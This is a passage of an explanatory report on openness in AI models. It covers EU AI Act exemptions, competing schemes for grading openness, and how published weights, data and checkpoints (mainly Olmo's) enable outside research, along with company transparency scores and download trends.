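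The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese-language report for the business outlet Yicai. Businesses that build on a model can also complain to the office if the provider's documentation or copyright policy falls short. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to publish their training summaries, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

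The EU also amended the Act in 2026, through the AI Omnibus package. Xinhua reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but it reports no postponement of the conditions for open-source models.

### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a company publishes a language model with 30 billion weights, free of charge, under Apache 2.0. It also publishes the inference code, a description of the architecture and instructions for use. It discloses nothing about training except that it used 15 trillion tokens of "web and licensed text".

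The model fails the Open Source AI Definition. Its parameters pass because they are released under Apache 2.0, which the Initiative approves. But the model would fail under any licence, because the company has published no training code and describes the data in a single phrase that would not help a skilled person build an equivalent system.

To apply the AI Act, one first has to estimate the computing power used in training. A common approximation is

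C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 reflects about two operations per weight and token to compute a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. Here C is about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 2.7 × 10²⁴. That is well above 10²³, the level at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat a language model as general-purpose, and about a quarter of the threshold for systemic risk.

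The company therefore qualifies for the exemption and need not write the technical documentation. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and "web and licensed text" is not enough for that summary. Even with the summary published, the model would fail the Initiative's definition, which requires the training code and a complete description of the data.

The two verdicts respond to different changes:

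| Release | Open Source AI Definition | AI Act exemption |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Fails | Applies |
| With training code and complete data information | Passes | Applies |
| The same, but the licence forbids commercial use | Fails | Does not apply |
| The same, under Apache 2.0, but the company charges for copies | Should pass | Does not apply |
| The same, free of charge, with ten times as many weights | Passes | Does not apply: about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations |

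Businesses that only fine-tune the model are unlikely to count as providers under the Act. CADE reports that someone who modifies a model may become a provider by using more than a third of its original training compute, a threshold of 9 × 10²³ operations for this model. By the same approximation, a hospital that fine-tuned all the weights on a billion tokens would use about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or one five-thousandth of the threshold.

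Many real releases resemble this example. In the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), half of the ten most-used open models had a licence that the Initiative approves, but they did not necessarily meet its definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the "data recipe" that the definition asks for. Beside this result, Mozilla mistakenly lists the ten points of the older software definition, which do not mention training data. The result depends on which releases count as notable, since OLMo passed the volunteers' test.

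### The American debate over open weights

In the United States, public debate in 2026 was about open weights and hardly touched on Open Source AI. In July the Open Source Initiative pointed to a *Wall Street Journal* report that leading American AI executives were alarmed about Chinese models. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Both sides were concerned with reusability, because a ban is only worth discussing for models that people can download and run.

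Supporters of open weights emphasised the benefits of running and adapting models independently. Scores of businesses backed open weights because they widen access to advanced AI and keep the market competitive. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) endorsed a statement by the Open Forum for AI, a university-led group, that called for more American open models because they offer local control and lower costs. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection wrote that three providers account for about 88% of the API usage in American businesses' working AI products. In his view, open weights let a business own what it would otherwise rent. Businesses can get all these benefits without knowing anything about the training data.

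The Open Source Initiative agreed that open weights help competition, but argued for transparency on the question of whether people can trust a model. Its example was a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot it. The researchers relied on Olmo's full training dataset and checkpoints, but the Initiative's own definition does not clearly require developers to publish either.

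## Scales and checklists that grade openness

A model released with everything except the code that filtered its training data fails the Open Source AI Definition, as does a model that its developer has never let anyone else use. To distinguish such cases, researchers and organisations have placed releases on scales, sorted them into classes or scored them by adding up points. The same model can receive very different ratings under different schemes.

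### A gradient of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access, drawing on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | The system in instalments | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app for entering prompts | Midjourney |
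| API | Queries from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | All components, including the training data | GPT-Neo, BLOOM |

Solaiman placed each system according to its original release. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, so it is classed as "gradual or staged" even though anyone can download it today. The scheme does not use points or partial credit. To count as fully open, a system needs only "a basic level of accessibility and documentation" across its components, so two fully open systems can differ a good deal in how well their developers explain them.

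The gradient mostly measures how freely outsiders can use a model. Transparency matters mainly at the last step, which depends on whether the developer publishes components such as the training data. A company that described its data in detail but kept the weights behind an API would stay at the API level. Solaiman does not treat a higher level as better. More openness makes audits and outside research easier but misuse harder to control, and the gradient is meant to help developers weigh these effects.

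### The Model Openness Framework

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes completeness from openness, which people often confuse. Completeness is about which of a model's components the developer has released, and openness is about whether each component's licence grants the four software freedoms. The framework lists 17 components, a few of them optional, and sorts models into three classes, each of which requires everything in the class below it. The last column of the table follows *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a presentation by one of the framework's designers.

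| Class | Main components it adds | What users can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III: Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Build products, fine-tune |
| II: Open Tooling | Code for training, inference and evaluation; evaluation data | Understand the training process, check benchmark claims |
| I: Open Science | Research paper, training data, data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints | Audit the whole process, build a similar model |

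A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, performance and risks, and a data card does the same for a dataset.

The framework gives no partial credit. A developer who published the weights, all the code and all the training data but no data card would not even reach Class III. The licence requirements are equally strict, and they are the clearest difference from Solaiman's gradient. Solaiman counts BLOOM as fully open, but White and colleagues call it only "source-available" because its licence forbids certain uses. A model whose weights carry such a licence gets no class.

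The 2024 paper makes one large exception for training data, which developers may release under any licence or none. A Class I model could therefore come with data that outsiders can inspect but have no right to redistribute. Le Hors's presentation is stricter and requires an open licence for every component. Pythia's dataset, which includes texts that are not openly licensed, would satisfy the paper's rule but probably not the presentation's.

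The Open Source AI Definition falls between Class II and Class I. It requires the code that processed the data, which Class II does not, but it does not clearly require the checkpoints and data that Class I does. The Open Source Initiative describes the three classes as degrees of availability, from some components to all of them.

Developers classify their own models on a website called the Model Openness Tool, where they choose a licence for each component from a menu. The tool treats any component left blank as unreleased, works out the model's class and supplies a badge for the project's page. Anyone who thinks a developer has misrepresented a model can file a dispute, but no central authority checks the entries, and White and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme depends on developers' honesty.

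### Indices that add up points

Other schemes give partial credit. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) graded 15 alternatives to ChatGPT on 13 features in three areas: availability of code, data and weights; documentation; and means of access. They rated each feature as open, partially open or closed. For example, a recognised open-source licence covering the whole system counted as open, a more restrictive or incomplete one as partially open, and an unclear one as closed. At most half of the projects shared the data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and none had a peer-reviewed paper about its system.

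The next version covered more than 45 systems and 14 features. According to *How Open Are Open Models?*, an open feature earned one point and a partially open feature, such as an API that required users to register, earned half a point. An early OLMo model scored highest among the language models, with 12.5 points out of 14 for 12 open features and one partially open feature. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) argued that any useful account of openness has to be composite, because a system has many parts, and graded, because each part can be more or less open.

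Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's current project is the European Open Source AI Index, produced by a small team of academics and volunteers at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The team assesses each model from public evidence, links to that evidence and invites corrections. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) compare openness to press freedom, which has legal, political and cultural sides, unlike temperature, which has only one. They launched the index with 15 features, but its website filters now list 12, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

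In August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index listed 123 models and model families. YuLan-Mini, from Renmin University's Gaoling School in Beijing, came first, Apertus second and Olmo fourth. BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, came third, although it would not qualify for any class under the Model Openness Framework. When a scheme adds up points, a model with a restrictive licence loses only part of the points for one feature, and good documentation can make up for the loss.

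The same arithmetic can rank a fine-tuned model far above the model it was built on. Tülu, which the Allen Institute made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1, ranked 33rd in the list, while Llama 3.1 ranked 89th. OpenChat ranked 26th and its base model, Llama 3, ranked 117th. The fine-tuned models probably ranked higher because their developers published their own data, code and papers. But those developers never had Meta's pretraining data and could not publish it, so outsiders cannot inspect most of what went into Tülu, despite its rank.

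A commercial benchmarking company, Artificial Analysis (2025), launched another index in December 2025. Its staff grade models on six elements, each from 0 to 3, using what developers have made public. The score is

S = 100 × (W + L + D + E + M + C) / 18,

where W is access to the weights, L the licence on the weights, D access to the training data, E the licence on that data, M disclosure of the training method, and C the availability and licensing of the training code. D and E are averages over pretraining and post-training. The company's written specification defines each grade. For pretraining data, a developer gets 1 for naming sources and describing the filtering, 2 for fully describing the mix and releasing more than a trillion tokens of it, and 3 for releasing everything.

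Artificial Analysis groups W and L as "availability" and the other four elements as "transparency". Its "transparency" category covers the right to reuse the data and code as well as the ability to inspect a model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by contrast, grades companies on disclosure.

### Three releases under two schemes

The table below compares three releases from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, which customers can use only as a service; OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b; and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 32B Think. Olmo's entry in the European Open Source AI Index links to the developer's own pages for each dataset, set of weights and code repository. The classes come from applying the Model Openness Framework's published rules, not from an official listing.

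| | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b | Olmo 3.1 32B Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | No | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Pretraining data | No | No | Yes: a main set of 5.5 trillion tokens and two of 100 billion |
| Post-training data | No | No | Yes: example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement-learning data |
| Training code | No | No | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | No | Yes |
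| Model Openness Framework | No class | No class | Class I, if the documents have open licences |
| Artificial Analysis, out of 100 | 6 | At least 33 | 89 |

GPT-5 earns one point out of 18 because customers can query it through an API that shows only part of its output. The open-weight model earns all 6 points for availability and none for data, which gives it 33 on the final scale before any points for disclosing its method.

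Olmo scores 16 out of 18, with 3 for every element except its data licence, which gets 1. It loses two points because people who reuse the data have to credit the source. Nothing about the data is hidden, so scientists can still inspect it. No model scored above 89 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in December 2026. The Allen Institute (Ai2) says on its site that open weights aren't enough and that data and code must be open too.

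The two schemes differ most on gpt-oss-120b. The Model Openness Framework requires a data card even for its lowest class, and OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the data, so the model gets no class, like GPT-5. On the points scale, it is well above GPT-5. The points are more informative for a business that wants to run a model on its own machines, since it can download gpt-oss-120b but not GPT-5. The framework's classification is more accurate for a researcher who needs the training data.

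### Equal totals, different models

A single score can hide the differences between transparency, reusability and extensibility. Suppose one developer releases a model's weights under Apache 2.0 and says nothing about how it made them. The model gets 3 + 3 = 6 points under the Artificial Analysis formula. Another developer keeps its weights private but offers an API that shows the full output (2 points), describes its main data sources (1) and publishes every important detail of its training method (3). That model also gets 6 points, and both score 33.

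Anyone with suitable hardware can run, share and fine-tune the first developer's model, but they can find out little about its origins. The second developer's customers can read a good account of the training, but they can't run the model themselves, give it to anyone or train it further. If that developer offered fine-tuning through its API, the score would not change, because the formula doesn't include extensibility.

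Totals also depend on which components the scorers include. Neither the Artificial Analysis formula nor the European index's list of features has a separate entry for intermediate checkpoints, which scientists need to study how a model changes during training. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that the Allen Institute released checkpoints with Olmo 3, but a developer could withhold them without losing a point on either index. Only the Model Openness Framework requires them, and only in Class I.

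Adding up points requires judging how much each feature matters, even when every feature has equal weight. *MusGO* (Batlle-Roca and colleagues, 2025) adapted Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's approach to models that generate music, where most training data is under copyright, and surveyed people in the field about the criteria. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) report that the respondents considered some features, such as open code, weights and documentation, more essential than others. People in a different profession would probably answer differently.

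A developer can also satisfy a checklist with documents that are of little use. The Model Openness Tool records a data card's licence but doesn't check the card's content. A card that read only "Text from the web, filtered for quality" could meet the requirement if it had a Creative Commons licence and nobody filed a dispute. This would go against the framework's intention, because Le Hors defines completeness as requiring components to be thorough and usable.

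Human graders do better, though not perfectly. The European index's entry for Olmo 3.1 includes comments on how detailed the documents are. But its evidence for the architecture is a 2024 conference paper, and the model came out in December 2025. This matters little here, because the entry also links to a long, recent technical paper. A less careful developer could get credit for years for documents about models it no longer distributes. Artificial Analysis tries to prevent this by counting only disclosures that are explicitly about the new release or that the developer has confirmed still apply.

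Defenders of indices can reply that nobody has to rely on the total. Artificial Analysis publishes the score for each component and plots availability against transparency, so the two imaginary models above would appear in different places on the chart. The European index lets readers filter by feature and compare models side by side. Someone who wants a model with published pretraining data can find one regardless of its other scores. White and colleagues sorted models into classes instead, which they called "more meaningful than a calculated index" because each class guarantees a known set of components.

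The reply is convincing about missing components, because the component scores keep nearly everything that the total loses. The total is then just a convenient way to sort a long list. The reply is less convincing about useless documents, because any undeserved point that a poor data card adds to the total is already in its component score. In practice, people are also likely to quote the total rather than the component scores.

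### Deciding what to grade

Unlike these schemes, which all start from a list of things that developers might release, Paris and colleagues started from the word "open" itself. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, they applied topic modelling, which automatically groups texts by the words they share, to 224,123 records of academic literature from many disciplines. They identified 98 concepts of openness, which they analysed by hand and arranged in a taxonomy. They conclude that discussions of open AI have drawn too narrowly on software's ideas of openness, and that people should consider openness in terms of actions and ethical objectives as well as the properties of a system.

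The checklists cover much less than that taxonomy. They record properties of a release, such as whether the weights are downloadable, but record little about what people do with it or whom it is supposed to serve. This is partly because an assessor can check in a few minutes whether a dataset is online, but would need a research project to establish whether a community benefited from it. The taxonomy is more useful for noticing what a scheme omits than for producing a longer checklist.

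In *Untangling AI Openness* (*Wisconsin Law Review*, 2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to the implication in most indices that a higher score is better. They argue that openness is not desirable in itself and that the law should consider each component separately, an approach they call "differential openness". They distinguish eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational control and records, the application built around the model, and the people who do the work. Several of these have no entry in the Model Openness Framework, which covers the model but leaves out most of the surrounding system.

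Each component can be more or less open, and each degree of openness helps with some goals and harms others. An index that awards three points for full release cannot show this tradeoff. For example, investigators found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used public dataset. The dataset's openness made this discovery possible, but it had also let other people download the images and train models on them.

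Nobel and colleagues warn that when lawmakers see only "open" and "closed", banning open AI becomes a realistic option, as it never was for open-source software in general. They cite a Californian bill, vetoed in 2024, with safety requirements that developers of powerful open-weight models could not have met, because developers can't monitor or update copies that other people have downloaded. They also criticise American policy documents for discussing almost nothing but weights. A government that considered each component separately could, for example, support the publication of safety records while limiting the release of certain weights.

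Grading openness is more flexible than setting a single threshold, but it leaves most of the hard decisions unresolved. Nobel and colleagues acknowledge that the components depend on one another. Training code, for example, is much less useful to someone without the data or computing power to run it. Regulators would also still need a pass-or-fail test to decide which companies owe a duty.

In the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warn that a licence and its definition give corporate lobbyists "a single pressure point", and they recommend a composite, graded approach instead of a single test. This would make lobbying harder because a company would have to influence many criteria, though it could still concentrate on the few that it fails.

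Policy proposals in 2026 combined the two approaches. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that the EU fund only projects that meet the Open Source AI Definition, and reward greater openness using the Model Openness Framework and a standard from the Digital Public Goods Alliance. The alliance certifies open software, data and other digital resources that serve the UN's development goals. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also recommends the Model Openness Framework as the reference for judging how open such systems are. The alliance had not yet certified any AI system when the paper was written.

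Under the European proposal, BLOOM's licence would rule it out, and grades would matter only for models that had already passed.

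## Transparency: what each released part lets an outsider check

Suppose someone asks a language model about a local dentist, and it gives the dentist's home phone number. The dentist would like to know whether the number was in the training data and whether the developer tried to keep such information out. What she or a researcher working for her can find out depends on which parts of the model the developer has published, so a score for openness won't help her much.

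### Documents and weights

The developer may write in its documentation that it removed personal data before training. The dentist can then see what the developer intended, but she can't check how well the removal worked from the documentation alone.

Outsiders learn some facts about a model only if its developer discloses them. IBM puts the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for finding good settings, the final pretraining run and post-training. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that outsiders would find such a figure very difficult to estimate. Developers also choose how to present what they disclose. Meta's model card reports training emissions of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent by one accounting method and zero by another, because Meta matches its electricity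 use with renewable energy. Both figures may be right, but nobody can check either from the model.

Researchers who have the weights can choose their own tests. They can ask about the dentist thousands of times, in any wording and at any temperature, and count how often the model gives the number. They can also see the probability that the model assigns to each digit, which may reveal that it has learned the number even if it rarely produces it. Customers of a closed model can run some of these tests, but the developer may block the questions or replace the model halfway through.

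The weights also let outsiders examine the model's inner workings. As a model processes text, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the model can record these, or change them and see what happens. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports one such experiment on an early checkpoint of a small Olmo 2 model. When a label occurred more than once in a prompt, the model tended to copy it. The researchers switched off sixteen attention heads, which are components that connect a word to earlier words in the text, and the margin in favour of the repeated label fell from +0.11 to −1.96. Because they had changed nothing else, they could conclude that the model relied on those heads for copying, not just that the heads were active at the time.

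No such experiment will show where the dentist's number came from. The weights contain no list of sources, and a model could have learned the number from one web page or from fifty.

### Training data and the code that filtered it

If the developer has published the training data, a researcher can investigate the dentist's first question by searching the text for the number, then reading and counting the documents that contain it. A novelist can search for her own chapters in the same way, and an examiner can search for exam questions. A simple search finds only exact matches, so it may miss a number with different spacing or a reworded question. Finding no match is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

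The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool searches an Olmo model's training data for long passages that appear word for word in the model's answer, and shows the documents that contain them. A match proves that the passage was in the data, but not that the model learned it from the document shown, because a common phrase may occur in thousands of others.

The dentist's second question was whether the developer tried to remove such numbers. The finished dataset is a poor guide to this because it contains only the text that was kept. The Olmo 3 team, for example, discarded nearly all the web documents it started with. The rules for removing text are in the code that prepared the data, which developers tend to publish along with the training code. If a rule deletes telephone numbers only in the American format, that would explain how a British dentist's number stayed in the dataset.

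If researchers can still get the original web pages, they can also rerun the filters on them and look at what is removed. For example, a filter for adult content might have removed pages about breast cancer, and nobody could tell that from the remaining pages.

### Checkpoints

The training data shows what a model could have learned, but not whether or when it did. To find that out, researchers give the same test to a series of checkpoints saved during training.

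*How2Everything* (2026) includes a benchmark of how-to procedures, which the researchers ran on many Olmo checkpoints. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 2 model scored 10.43 at the end of pretraining, 22.29 after mid-training (a short stage on carefully chosen data), and 27.36 after post-training. About 70% of the improvement after pretraining therefore came during mid-training. Someone with only the final weights would have seen only the last score and might well have credited post-training. In the 1-billion-weight model, post-training slightly lowered the score. Because the mid-training data is also public, researchers can investigate what caused the gain at that stage.

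Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, asked whether different models acquire skills in the same order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. Another 38 composite tasks chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested nine models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights, using about 20 checkpoints of each from no later than the first trillion tokens of training. They dated the emergence of a skill by the rule

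t*(τ, m) = min { t : a(τ, m, t) > 0.8 },

where a(τ, m, t) is the share of questions in task τ that model m answers exactly right at checkpoint t. In words, a skill emerges at the first checkpoint where the model gets more than 80% right.

For each pair of models, Liu and colleagues then computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models acquire the skills in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, finding facts in a passage, logic, simple world knowledge and finally arithmetic with several steps. Models usually learned composite tasks after their parts. The researchers also used a model's activations and its progress on other tasks to predict how its accuracy on a composite task would develop, without testing it on that task during training. These predictions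 accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model.

The agreement between models depends on the fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead dated a skill from the point where a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, the consistent order disappeared. The shared order may therefore partly reflect how hard the tasks are, since any model will take longer to get 80% right on a hard one. The paper also reports 45 pairs of models, although the nine it lists make only 36. Liu and colleagues published their data and code, so readers can look into the discrepancy.

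The more often a developer published checkpoints, the more precisely researchers can tell when a model learned an ability. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the Allen Institute released a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens for Olmo 3, which has 7 billion weights, while the Apertus team released one about every 210 billion tokens for its model with 8 billion weights. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the larger Olmo 2 model had mostly learned after 42 billion tokens to withhold a label when none had recurred. If its first checkpoint had come at 210 billion tokens, the researchers would have known only that the model learned this before then.

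Few developers publish enough checkpoints for such work. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes checkpoints from pretraining as relatively rare, so it relies mainly on Olmo 2. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 checkpoints for a single small Olmo 2 model. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), which compares language models with the human brain, also relies mainly on Olmo 2, because the researchers knew of no better model under 10 billion weights with enough checkpoints.

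When most of the evidence comes from the same few model families, researchers could mistake a quirk of Olmo's training for a general fact about language models. The brain study took the sensible precaution of repeating its experiments on two Pythia models, but this doesn't always work. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* also tried a Pythia model, but the model did no better than chance on the paper's task at any checkpoint.

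### Teaching Olmo invented facts

Checkpoints alone can't show which text a model learned a particular fact from. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) addressed this by adding invented facts to the training data. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that Olmo could not already have been trained on them.

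The researchers took checkpoints of two Olmo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, from three points in pretraining: after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They resumed pretraining from each checkpoint on Olmo's original data, but replaced a small part of some batches with the invented passages. A batch is the group of texts that the training program processes before each step, which is one adjustment of the weights. In one version, the same passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart. In another, it appeared in ten different wordings, and in a third it appeared only once. Training then continued as normal.

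Chang and colleagues tracked what the model had learned with 1,800 fill-in-the-blank tests, 15 for each passage. Five repeated a sentence from the passage, five paraphrased it, and five required the model to combine several sentences. For each test they recorded ℓ, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct phrase. The immediate gain from one encounter with a passage is

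E = ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before),

where "before" is the moment just before the encounter and "peak" is the highest value in the next 50 steps. The share of the total gain that the model still holds t steps after the last peak is

R(t) = [ℓ(last peak + t) − ℓ(start)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(start)],

where "start" is the moment before the first encounter. If ℓ rises from −10 to −6 and later sinks to −9, the model has kept a quarter of what it gained.

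The probability of the right answer jumped whenever the model trained on a passage, then fell until the passage appeared again. Repeating identical text produced bigger jumps than rewording it, but also faster forgetting, and by the end of the 2,000 steps the gains were similar. Forgetting followed a power law, so it was fast at first and then slowed. Models trained on larger batches forgot more slowly.

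The larger model gained more from each encounter than the smaller one. More surprisingly, a checkpoint that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion. The result was the same when Chang and colleagues kept the size of the training adjustments constant, which suggests that the usual practice of making smaller adjustments late in pretraining doesn't explain it.

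They conclude that a model learns a little of a fact each time it appears in the training data, then loses some of that gain before the fact appears again. This would explain why language models are bad at obscure facts, which may appear too rarely for a model to retain. It would also help explain why removing duplicates from the data produces better models.

Chang and colleagues chose Olmo because the Allen Institute had published its checkpoints, the exact batches of training data and the optimizer states. An optimizer state is a record of the training program's recent adjustments, without which training can't resume as if it had never stopped. With only the final weights, the researchers could have fine-tuned a finished model on the invented passages, but that would not have shown how a model learns during pretraining. The Open Source Initiative is therefore right to cite this experiment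 in its argument for transparency.

*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024), another study of Olmo checkpoints, appears to contradict part of this result. It found that checkpoints from late in pretraining were worse at acquiring new knowledge and forgot more, and that those from the middle did best overall. The two findings may be compatible, because Chang and colleagues measured the immediate gain from single encounters, while the other team trained the checkpoints further and tested their knowledge at the end. Both teams used public checkpoints, so anyone with enough computing power can run the two tests side by side.

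### How much companies disclose

Most companies publish far less than the Allen Institute. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has tracked their disclosures since 2023. For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators range from the size of the training data to the protection of whistleblowers. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then offer corrections or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The index leaves out non-profit and academic developers, so neither Olmo nor Apertus appears in it.

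The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the team rewrote most of the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, nine were unchanged, and 36 were revised, some of them to be deliberately stricter. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and they did badly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four, the average would have been about 49.

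Even so, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Mistral's fell by 37 points. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, improved considerably.

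Five of the companies had published the weights of their flagship models. Of these, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Writer scored 72 without publishing its weights, so a company can disclose a good deal about a model that nobody else can run.

| Company | Weights public | Total score | Points for how it acquired data | Points for properties of the data | Training code public |
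|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 95 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Writer | No | 72 | 58% | 40% | No |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | 66 | 92% | 0% | No |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 32 | 17% | 20% | No |
| Meta | Yes | 31 | 33% | 20% | No |
| Alibaba | Yes | 26 | 17% | 20% | No |

AI21 Labs would help the dentist less than its total score suggests. It explained fairly fully how it acquired its data, but scored no points for disclosing the data's size, languages or subject matter, for giving a third party access to it, or for describing it well enough for others to replicate it. Seven other companies also scored none of these five points. The average for this group of indicators was 15%, the lowest in the index.

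Companies disclose more about how well their models perform, which helps them sell the models. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' capabilities. Only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

### What people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined how open developers were about the training data of the most downloaded models. The study analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Taking the 200 most downloaded models of each week produced a sample of 2,875 models, which accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Paid annotators read each model's documentation and recorded whether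 the developer had named the training datasets and whether the main ones were public.

| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data named and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Nothing disclosed about training data | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

This steep decline covers models for images, speech and video as well as language, and models that generate text made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. Models that classify text or convert it into numbers for searching fell from about three quarters of downloads up to 2022 to 22.9% in 2025. Some of the decline may therefore have happened because people began to download different kinds of models, rather than because the developers of any one kind became more secretive.

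The figures also overstate how often data is available, because the annotators considered only the added data when a model was built from an existing one. A fine-tuned version of Llama could therefore count as having available data, as with Tülu in the European index.

The same rule can also make them look worse. Many people download compressed copies of models, which need less memory. If the copy's maker mentioned no additional data, the annotators recorded that nothing had been disclosed, even when the original model's data was public. Compressed models grew from almost none of the downloads to 12.2%, so they could account for a noticeable part of the rise in non-disclosure. They probably don't explain all of it, because the non-disclosure share had already more than doubled by 2023, when compressed models made up only 1.1% of downloads.

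The count by Mozilla of 16 notable open releases, none of them with a full data recipe, fits the same pattern.

### Why developers withhold data

Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason not to disclose their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A searchable dataset would let every author check for their own books, and even a detailed list of sources would make a claim easier to prepare. A developer might therefore prefer secrecy even if it believed its training was lawful. Authors, however, have a strong argument for disclosure, because they can't object to a use of their work if they have no way to discover it.

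Competition also gives developers a reason for secrecy. Preparing good data is expensive, as IBM's $4 million shows, and a rival could copy a published recipe at almost no cost. Longpre and colleagues expect developers to have more incentive to restrict access as models become more valuable. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may also keep their computing power secret because they regard it as a competitive advantage.

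Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure is largely a matter of choice, and doubt that lawsuits and competition explain much of the secrecy. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources used to build its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. If those pressures made secrecy unavoidable, the companies should have disclosed more similar amounts.

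This argument is good but probably understates the differences between the companies. IBM's model cost about $10 million to develop, while a leading system costs hundreds of millions, so IBM had less to lose by explaining how its model worked. Wan and colleagues themselves observe that developers disclose the least about the models that probably used the most computing power.

IBM also stood to gain from transparency, because businesses that build products on a model take on some of its risks and want to know what went into it. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy for that reason. The three highest scorers in the index all sell mainly to businesses, yet one company that refused to take part told the team that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies with business customers.

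Privacy is a better reason for withholding some of the training data. If a developer published all of it, a person could check whether it contained her telephone number, but anyone else could find the number too. The same problem arises with users' conversations with a chatbot. This is a reason to restrict who can read the text, but it hardly justifies hiding how much text there is, which languages it is in or how the developer filtered it.

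A developer could also let approved researchers search the data, or search it on behalf of anyone who asks about their own details. Few companies seem to have tried giving researchers access. At least 11 of the 13 companies in the index did not earn the point for giving a third party direct access to their training data.

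## Reusability: licences, hardware and access to a market

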